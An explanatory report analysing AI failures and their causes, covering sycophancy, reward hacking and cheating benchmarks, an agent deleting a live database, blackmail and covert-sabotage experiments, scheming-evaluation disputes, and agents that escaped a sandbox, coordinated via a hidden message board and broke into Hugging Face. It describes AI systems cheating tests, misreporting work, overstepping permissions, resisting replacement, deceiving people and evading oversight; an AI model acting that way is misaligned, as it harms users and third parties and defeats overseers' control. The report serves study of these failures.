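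OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that helps them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

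OpenAI's written guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so the company had described U correctly. Its mistake was in R.

OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop the update. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that users liked the model, but it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it had the same flaw as the reward it was supposed to check. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because the numbers were positive, and later said this was "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on a Friday, adjusted the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday.

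OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company didn't publish an experiment separating these effects. Still, nobody attacked the model, and a model can flatter users without having a plan.

### A bad instruction: tasks that nobody can complete honestly

A user can also cause a specification failure after a model has been trained, by giving it an ambiguous or impossible instruction. When the furniture maker's agent came across an invoice without bank details, it could not both follow its instruction and pay safely, and the instruction did not specify which took priority.

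*ImpossibleBench* (2025) studies this situation using coding tasks altered so that the tests contradict the written description. An agent can pass only by cheating, and the right response is to stop and report the contradiction. Leading models frequently cheated instead, and stronger models generally did so more often. Most real tasks are possible, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary work, but people do set impossible tasks by accident. According to the AI safety group Redwood Research, when OpenAI's agents looked for ways to cheat in a test in July 2026, they had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

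Ambiguous instructions can have a similar effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A programmer would probably take this to mean that the client will use the tests to check the work, but an agent can also take it to mean that passing the tests is the task itself. In the first round, before the agents had seen what any teammate did, 33% of them cheated.

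### Bad permissions: the PocketOS database

Permissions are what a system is technically able to do, which may be much more than anyone wants it to do. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The founder described the incident in a post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

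PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine job in its staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers try out changes. The agent ran into a problem with a login credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which required access to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its job. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete anything in the account. The agent sent one command, which deleted the database and its backups within nine seconds. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who came to collect their cars.

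The agent's written rules included a ban on running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them (git is a program that tracks versions of code). Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't strictly cover it, though it was obviously meant to prevent this kind of damage. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted the rule and wrote that deleting a volume was far worse than the example the rule gave. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the real limits have to be built into the systems that carry out the commands.

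Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's about the main events. The command carried a valid token, so Railway's system carried it out, as it would have for any other program. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older route that the agent used had no such delay. Crane wrote that Railway gave customers no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab lists several kinds with narrower access and concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose.

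Railway recovered the data two days later and has since added the 48-hour delay to the older route. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" in a statement to ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). He also mentioned the unrestricted token and the missing delay, which explain the damage better, since the agent could have made the same decision with a narrower token and done no damage.

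The agent still made a bad decision, and some of it may have been an ordinary error. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. This is weak evidence, because a model's explanation of its earlier behaviour is newly generated text, not a record of what caused that behaviour. A wrong guess also wouldn't explain why the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the job.

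In a similar accident nine months earlier, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live data during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive said the company had responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. Like Railway, Replit changed what an agent could reach, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent following rules.

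### How often current agents cheat

The best public comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data.

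Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes tests in which Gray Swan uses scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

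| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences in the table mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between 4% and 60% is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

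All of these models faced the same scenarios with the same loopholes, yet one cheated about 80 times as often as another. That difference must come from the models, and therefore largely from how their developers trained them. Some models almost always do the task properly despite the loopholes, so an imperfect task doesn't make cheating unavoidable.

Benchmarks don't show what goes wrong most often in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* includes a published set of 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI model sorted the complaints into categories that can overlap, and nobody verified that the reported events happened. The model labelled 43.4% of the complaints as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, but only 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as tampering with tests. Agents may overstep their instructions more often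 than they game a score, or users may notice a missing database sooner than an altered test.

### When a model knows the rule and breaks it

In the worked example, the outcome would have been the same whether or not the agent understood that its developer wanted a repair. Some agents evidently do understand what their developers want. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes a log in which an agent acknowledged a restriction on modifying tests and then wrote a new file into the project's test folder. This is a mild case, because adding a file may not break the rule as written.

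The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more serious cases in July 2026. It gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks with clear rules and a defined route to the solution. All five tried to get around the rules, sometimes by doing things the rules explicitly prohibited, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

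Some researchers would still call this a specification failure, because R is 1 when the tests pass, even if the agent noted that its developer wouldn't approve. A model can learn what rules mean from text and learn to cheat from rewards, and a score that ignores the rules gives it no reason to use its knowledge of them to avoid cheating. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that the gap between score and quality is "a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent". Gui takes a similar view. Some models in those experiments realised they were in a test sandbox and kept looking for the answer, which Gui calls a learned shortcut rather than a sign of intelligence.

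Others object that a person who writes "do not do this" has specified the task well enough. Anyone who still wants to call the result a "specification failure" then has to blame the reward used in training. But almost everything a model tends to do comes from training, including any aim that nobody assigned, so the term would also cover emergent goals and would no longer separate one kind of failure from another. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* emphasises the model's role, describing one that "pursues a goal through unintended or unauthorised means". *Documented AI Agent Incidents* goes further and describes 25 cases as involving both overreach and deception by the agent. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

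Vaid's experiments give this side some support, because most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when a label marked it as rejected. If they had cheated only because they misunderstood what was acceptable, the label should have stopped them. Deception is more ambiguous evidence than it looks, because hiding a cheat from a reviewer also raises the score when the reviewer's opinion counts toward it.

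The two sides mostly agree about where the behaviour comes from, but they disagree about whether a flawed score is still a good enough explanation once the model knows it is breaking the rules. An experiment could help to settle that in a particular case. Suppose the furniture maker's agent writes "bank details unverified" in its notes and pays the invoice anyway. The developer could retrain it with a score that counts only payments to verified accounts. If the agent stops, the old score was probably the main cause. If it keeps breaking rules on jobs where this doesn't improve its score, the score is no longer enough to explain what it does. Cheating learned in training can also spread to other kinds of misconduct, so a flawed score could fully explain a model's behaviour at first but not later.

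## When is an AI system pursuing a goal nobody gave it?

AI agents routinely set goals for themselves. An agent assigned to fix a program may decide to download a software library first, as Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp*. Nobody gave it that goal, but it raises no concern because it serves the assigned task. An agent that breaks rules to finish its task, or misbehaves in the same way across unrelated tasks, is harder to interpret.

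### Three grades

Such behaviour comes in three grades, depending on how much of it the assigned task can explain. An agent using *unintended means* does its assigned job in a way nobody approved, as the furniture maker's agent did when it paid an unverified account to clear an overdue invoice. A *general tendency* comes from training and appears across unrelated tasks. If the same agent also invented delivery dates when suppliers didn't reply and altered a stock count that wouldn't balance, a badly worded instruction about invoices could no longer explain its behaviour.

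A *concealed aim* is a stable goal that the agent pursues in many situations and hides from the people in charge. Researchers call this scheming, or "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals".

Every concealed aim that arose from training counts as emergent goal-directed behaviour, but a general tendency counts only if it aims at a particular result. An agent that acquires computing capacity regardless of its job has such a tendency, even if it does so openly, while an agent that cuts corners whenever a job gets hard just has a bad habit.

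### Four tests

A developer can tell the grades apart by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the agent. In the table, "believes" means only that the agent's behaviour depends on information about whether anyone is watching.

| Change | Unintended means | General tendency | Concealed aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the task: tell the agent to leave unverified invoices unpaid | Misconduct stops | May continue in another form | Continues when the agent has a chance |
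| Remove the obstacle: supply the missing bank details | Stops | Often stops until the next obstacle | Continues, because the obstacle wasn't the reason |
| Change the setting: have the agent schedule deliveries | Disappears | Reappears | Reappears and serves the same end |
| Change whether the agent believes it is watched | Makes little difference | May make a difference | Gets worse when the agent believes it is unwatched |

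Each test needs many runs because the same agent can behave differently each time. If an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs and a developer's correction has no effect, there is still a 35% chance that ten runs will show no misconduct (0.9¹⁰). With thirty runs, the chance falls to 4%. An agent with a concealed aim might also recognise the tests and behave well in all of them, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

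### The UK AI Security Institute incident

On the morning of 28 July 2026, monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an AI agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

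The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in total. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they weren't independent events.

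Willison (2026) reproduces the sequence of events from the institute's technical report. The agent searched GitHub for keywords related to its challenge and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code under the title "Fix crash by adding fallback" and created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. It also emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented identities and hid a prompt injection in a bug report for other people's coding agents to read. A suspicious member of the public tried the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

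When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. A summary of its reasoning shows it planned to delay the second account's supporting comment by a few minutes so the comment would look independent. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Another agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

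A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The internet access was intentional, so nothing had escaped from a sandbox. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access.

### Applying the tests

Some of the prompts were faulty and led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, which is a specification failure like the impossible coding tasks. Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering either. But correcting the task was not enough to prevent such conduct, because UK AISI found similar conduct in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

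The effect of removing the obstacle is less clear. The challenge was hard even with a sound prompt, and the institute's account doesn't include a comparison with an easy version. Still, every action it describes was a step toward completing the challenge, and the institute concluded that the agent acted "to complete the task it had been set".

For the remaining tests, the best evidence comes from an October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which put the model into simulated copies of the original evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A sincere belief that everything was simulated would explain the July attack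 quite well, but it can't explain those cases.

Järviniemi and colleagues got similar results with models from other developers, although Mythos 5 behaved worst, so a quirk of one company's training is a less likely explanation. But they changed the setting only a little. Every version was still a hacking exercise, so we can't infer from the results how Mythos 5 would behave if it were paying invoices. Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe in its own assessment, citing overreach and dishonesty (Arghire, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, 2026). The two organisations disagreed about whether newer models did better because their training had improved or because they had recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

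There is clear evidence that the agent used unintended means to pursue the goal the institute had assigned. There is fairly good evidence of a general tendency to break rules when a hacking task is difficult, and very little of a concealed aim. The agent lied persistently, but the lies the institute describes were meant for the project's maintainers and other GitHub users. Deceiving the target is normal in this kind of attack, whereas scheming means deceiving the people who supervise the system. The agents also made no attempt to break out of their sandbox or attack the institute's own systems.

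In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing routes their operators hadn't authorised, despite the companies' huge financial incentives to prevent it. These views are fairly close, since Mitchell is describing unintended means and Hobbhahn a general tendency, and neither requires the agent to have had a goal of its own. But Mitchell's explanation doesn't account for the fake reviewer very well, because a competent human tester asked to hack a practice network doesn't start deceiving strangers.

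### Narrow training, broad misconduct

In several experiments, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour has made it behave badly more generally. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. It then wrote insecure code 80% of the time. Scimex's *AIs behaving badly* reports that a fifth of its answers to unrelated questions were bad too, whereas the original model gave no such answers. In reply to a request for its philosophical views, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

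*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, reproduced the result and found that it isn't specific to code. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

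The researchers also found a likely mechanism. The internal pattern that can give early warning of misalignment was strongest for text about morally dubious characters. When they added this "toxic persona" pattern to the original GPT-4o, it became misaligned, and when they subtracted it from the retrained models, the misconduct declined. A model trained on bad car advice may in effect have learned to write as a bad character, which would explain why it also gives harmful advice on other subjects, such as recommending a bank robbery.

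Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. OpenAI's researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers and got broad misalignment again, even though a reward carries far less information than a written example. So a bad enough reward can turn a specification failure into a general tendency. In a more realistic case, they trained a model to reward-hack on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

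None of this looks like a stable aim. Robbing banks and enslaving humanity don't serve a single goal, and about 200 harmless training examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

A later replication, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), found the effect in two open-weight model families, Qwen and Phi-4, but it varied a lot between questions. One model's average harmlessness score ranged from 73 out of 100 on some questions to 99 on others, and the questions from the original experiment nearly always produced the worst results. Models trained on the most downvoted chemistry answers from a public forum became broadly misaligned, as expected, but so did models trained on the most upvoted answers, to a smaller degree. Further training of any kind may therefore cause part of the effect by weakening a model's earlier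 safety training.

### From reward hacking to sabotage

Betley's team gave the model bad examples on purpose. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the same thing could happen as a by-product of ordinary training. They trained models in coding environments that Anthropic also uses to train its real products and that contained loopholes. Some models learned about the loopholes from hints in their instructions, and others from synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, added to their earlier training. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on tests unrelated to coding.

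Nobody outside Anthropic could check this directly, because its models and training environments are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of UK AISI rebuilt the experiment from public parts. They used two sizes each of the open-weight models Olmo and GPT-OSS and a set of programming problems with three loopholes.

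When the instructions described the loopholes but asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them anyway. Misalignment was much less consistent. Averaged across the tests, it reached 4.0% to 6.4% in the worst of these runs. With synthetic documents instead of hints, the small Olmo model reached 12.8% in one run, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65% of attempts on one test. The effect of the loopholes was smaller than 12.8%, since a comparison model that had the same training with the loopholes closed also became slightly more misaligned. The larger Olmo model showed a clearer increase over its comparison model. When the researchers accidentally combined documents and hints, misalignment in the larger GPT-OSS model fell.

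Golechha and colleagues also found that training on the synthetic documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen. Training on documents about cheating may therefore account for some of the apparent effect of learning to cheat. Reward hacking can lead to other misconduct, but not reliably, and the open experiments haven't established why it does in some cases and not in others.

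### Blackmail in staged scenarios

In other experiments, researchers put a model in a difficult situation without changing its training. In a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, the model worked as an email agent at a fictional company and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the man responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Lynch and colleagues called this behaviour agentic misalignment.

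The researchers designed the scenario to leave two real options, blackmail or replacement. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes one of the researchers as saying that getting models to blackmail "wasn't trivial". The team had to make the chief executive unreachable, have colleagues' appeals fail and set an imminent deadline. The 96% rate therefore comes from a situation built to produce blackmail, and provides almost no evidence of how often an office assistant would try it.

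When the researchers asked Claude to judge whether the scenario was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded the scenario was a test. If Claude had simply been playing along with obvious fiction, it should have blackmailed more often when it thought the scenario was a test. But the researchers didn't control which conclusion Claude reached, so something else about a run, such as how closely Claude attended to the emails, might have affected both the conclusion and the blackmail.

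Newer Claude models do much better on the original blackmail tests, so Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for other failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). In one test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. It finds messages in which it has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's capacity for a kind of introspection. The project lead has overruled it and limited where it can post. In one run, Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job would attract attention, so it instead replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted the swap only after the project lead asked pointed questions.

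Gemini covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20, while ten other models never did in 200 runs. Many of those ten interfered without permission but told the team. Lynch and colleagues caution against using these figures to rank models, because they were searching for failures and had refined the scenario partly on Gemini.

This comes closer to a concealed aim than the GitHub attack does, because Gemini deceived its supervisors about work they had assigned. Lynch and colleagues saw similar sabotage when Gemini was a cybersecurity agent and when it was a personal assistant facing shutdown. But Gemini's objection came from the old messages in the scenario, so the experiment shows that the model will secretly defend an aim it finds in its files, not that training gave it that aim.

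### The dispute over evidence for scheming

Summerfield and colleagues, who also work at UK AISI, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of real language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that much of Nim's signing was a jumble of signs for things he wanted.

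Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on AI: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and overstated conclusions. In a well-known story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a hired worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested hiring the worker and did the browsing. One paper counted unexpected chess moves as attempts to hack the game, although a strange move may just be a bad one.

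They also suggest a useful control for experiments that give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and allowing itself to be shut down. A researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert and then mention that another is better. If its dessert recommendations are as inconsistent as its responses to being shut down, the shutdown result is probably due to contradictory instructions rather than self-preservation. They claim only that the evidence at the time couldn't settle whether models scheme, not that scheming is impossible.

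Researchers who study scheming have conceded part of this. In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, Apollo Research wrote that its tests measure both the ability and the inclination to scheme, and that the two are hard to separate. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, from joint work with Apollo in 2025, described seriously harmful scheming as a future risk and reported no evidence that deployed models could suddenly start it. *SchemeArena* (2026) is an attempt to improve the method by varying conditions separately, including whether an agent knows it is being monitored.

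Even careful projects can mismeasure scheming. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a program that appeared to catch OpenAI's o1 scheming. The program had counted an empty file as a violation before the model did anything, and 676 of the 712 affected runs were false alarms. The same kind of program reported that Claude Opus 4.6 reacted to the launch of a harmful AI system only 12% of the time. Claude had reacted in all 60 runs, but usually by objecting openly, which the program didn't count. The paper also reports that telling models they were under evaluation, rather than in real use, made almost no difference to what they did. That result seems to conflict with the blackmail figures of 55% and 6.5%, although the scenarios and models were different.

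Apollo's main new evidence in 2026 has the kind of control that the sceptics asked for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with OpenAI, tests whether a model does what its developers want or what it expects its grader to reward. Normally both lead to the same behaviour, so behaviour alone can't show which one the model is following. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding job that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

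The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty, a difference of 78 percentage points. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a difference of 16 points. The two copies differed only in the documents, so what the model had learned about its grader must have caused the difference. Training a different model to reward-hack similarly raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

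This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a general tendency to seek reward. The tendency appeared on average across 14 coding tests, as well as in the promise experiment. But this is not yet evidence of a concealed aim, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other goal, and their method doesn't separate the two. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so a released model might behave differently.

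Another problem with testing finished models is that they increasingly recognise the tests. In May 2026, Apollo Research reported on its *Scheming research* page that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen. On 9 July, Apollo reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Less than three weeks later, Sol took its two unsanctioned actions in the UK institute's test. Apollo wasn't necessarily wrong, since an agent can break rules to finish an assigned hacking task without scheming against its supervisors.

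## What kind of failure was the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Investigators have documented this case better than any other "rogue AI" incident. Their evidence points mainly to a specification failure, made worse by habits the main model had learned in training. No hostile user directed the agents, and there is no sign that anyone poisoned the training data. But the flawed tasks and bad habits could not have caused the break-in without failures in security and human decisions.

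### From the first notes to the disclosure

OpenAI's sandboxes gave agents access to Artifactory, a storage program for software packages, so that they could install tools without using the internet directly. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and agents that were supposed to work separately were now using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May some of them had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

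People at OpenAI noticed some of this early. OpenAI wrote in a technical report published on 26 August that around late May an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and, although this was forbidden, the internet. On 27 June, staff on call traced a monitoring alert to agents that were using the board while taking a cybersecurity test. They advised that the test didn't need to stop.

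On 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. The security team discovered that agents had gained administrator access, so it rebuilt the program and closed the routes it knew about, which also erased the board. According to OpenAI, the people leading this response did not know the board existed. Cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July.

The next day, agents reached the internet by a new route and started a new board. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials publicly exposed and posted them for the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and collected passwords for other internal systems.

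Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned of its role only because agents had also attacked its research systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. Credentials found in the investigation that followed matched ones stolen from Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

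### The test and the models

The test was ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises reading what the agents had written. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, some of which ran for days. About 1,200 used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to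 work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

### Would it have happened without this?

One way to assign causes is to ask whether the agents would still have broken into Hugging Face if a single cause had been removed and everything else had stayed the same. Lawyers call this the but-for test. A well-known weakness is that if either of two causes would have been enough, removing just one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. The test also counts trivial conditions, such as the electricity supply, as causes. Its advantage is that it requires evidence that a cause made a difference, not just that it was present.

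| Contributing cause | Would the break-in have happened without it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that no model had solved | Probably not | Strong statistical link |
| Rewards for out-of-bounds behaviour in training | Probably not on this scale | A rising trend, but no experiment |
| Production safeguards left out of the test | Probably not on this scale | An experiment after the incident |
| Any one software flaw or shared credential | Yes | Agents got out again after repairs |
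| Some route from the sandbox to the internet | No | Agents had no other way to reach Hugging Face |
| The decision to continue after the 27 June alert | Depends on what staff would have done instead | OpenAI's own account |
| Messages between agents | Perhaps a much smaller one | Agents' messages and written reasoning |

**Unsolved tasks.** No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47). An agent started the main board after concluding that the flaw it had to use could not reveal the flag. The notes in May also began when an agent could not complete a task as intended. The July board would probably not have grown as it did if every task had been solvable, or if the agents had readily stopped and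 reported the ones that weren't.

Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible by the intended method. OpenAI's models had solved all but 22% of the tasks at least once, so if the estimate is right, they had "solved" some of the impossible ones, possibly because OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, not how the agent got it.

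After the incident, OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that agents had earned rewards by breaking out of their tasks. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site had no setting for this, so the agent took control of the machine to change the time. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly did this kind of probing and shared data with other agents through forbidden channels.

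One would expect those trends if the rewards were reinforcing the behaviour, but nobody has published a test of a copy of the model trained without those rewards. Models from other developers also attacked outsiders in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, so an agent doesn't need this training to behave this way.

The UK institute's evidence came entirely from hacking exercises. In the examples from training, the same model family also broke rules while copying a library and editing a post, which makes a general tendency a more likely explanation than a quirk of hacking tests.

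**Missing safeguards.** The best experimental evidence about any of these causes comes from a test that OpenAI built after the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. The technical report describes these experiments as preliminary, but they suggest that the agents' software and instructions made a very large difference to whether they broke out.

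A hundredfold reduction might not have been enough, though, because it would still have left seven of the 700 attackers, and single agents made several of the key discoveries. But seven agents would have had much less help from one another, so harm could have fallen by more than a hundredfold. It is also unclear how well the result applies to the research model, because OpenAI didn't name the model it tested and had locked the research model away after the incident.

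OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards during these tests, but not to go without others. A filter that blocks hacking makes it impossible to measure hacking. A monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff doesn't interfere with the measurement, yet OpenAI wasn't running one. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI tuned its monitoring to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. An alert also achieves little if the people who receive it let the test continue.

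**Software flaws and shared credentials.** On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed a credential that many agents shared, blocked the flawed parts of Artifactory that it knew about and erased the board. Within days agents had internet access, a new board and, eventually, administrator access again. No single flaw was necessary, because the agents kept looking until they found another. They did need a shared service with its own connection to the internet. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment.

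The attack also depended on credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed and on previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software.

If the staff on call had stopped the test on 27 June and fixed only the flaw in front of them, it might have made little difference, since the July repairs didn't hold. If they had told senior staff that supposedly isolated agents were cooperating, OpenAI might have kept the tests paused until it understood why. The decision to resume on 7 July is easier to judge because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started after it. Without the restart, there would have been no break-in that week.

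OpenAI published two descriptions of this failure on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the shorter public summary that they "should have" done so.

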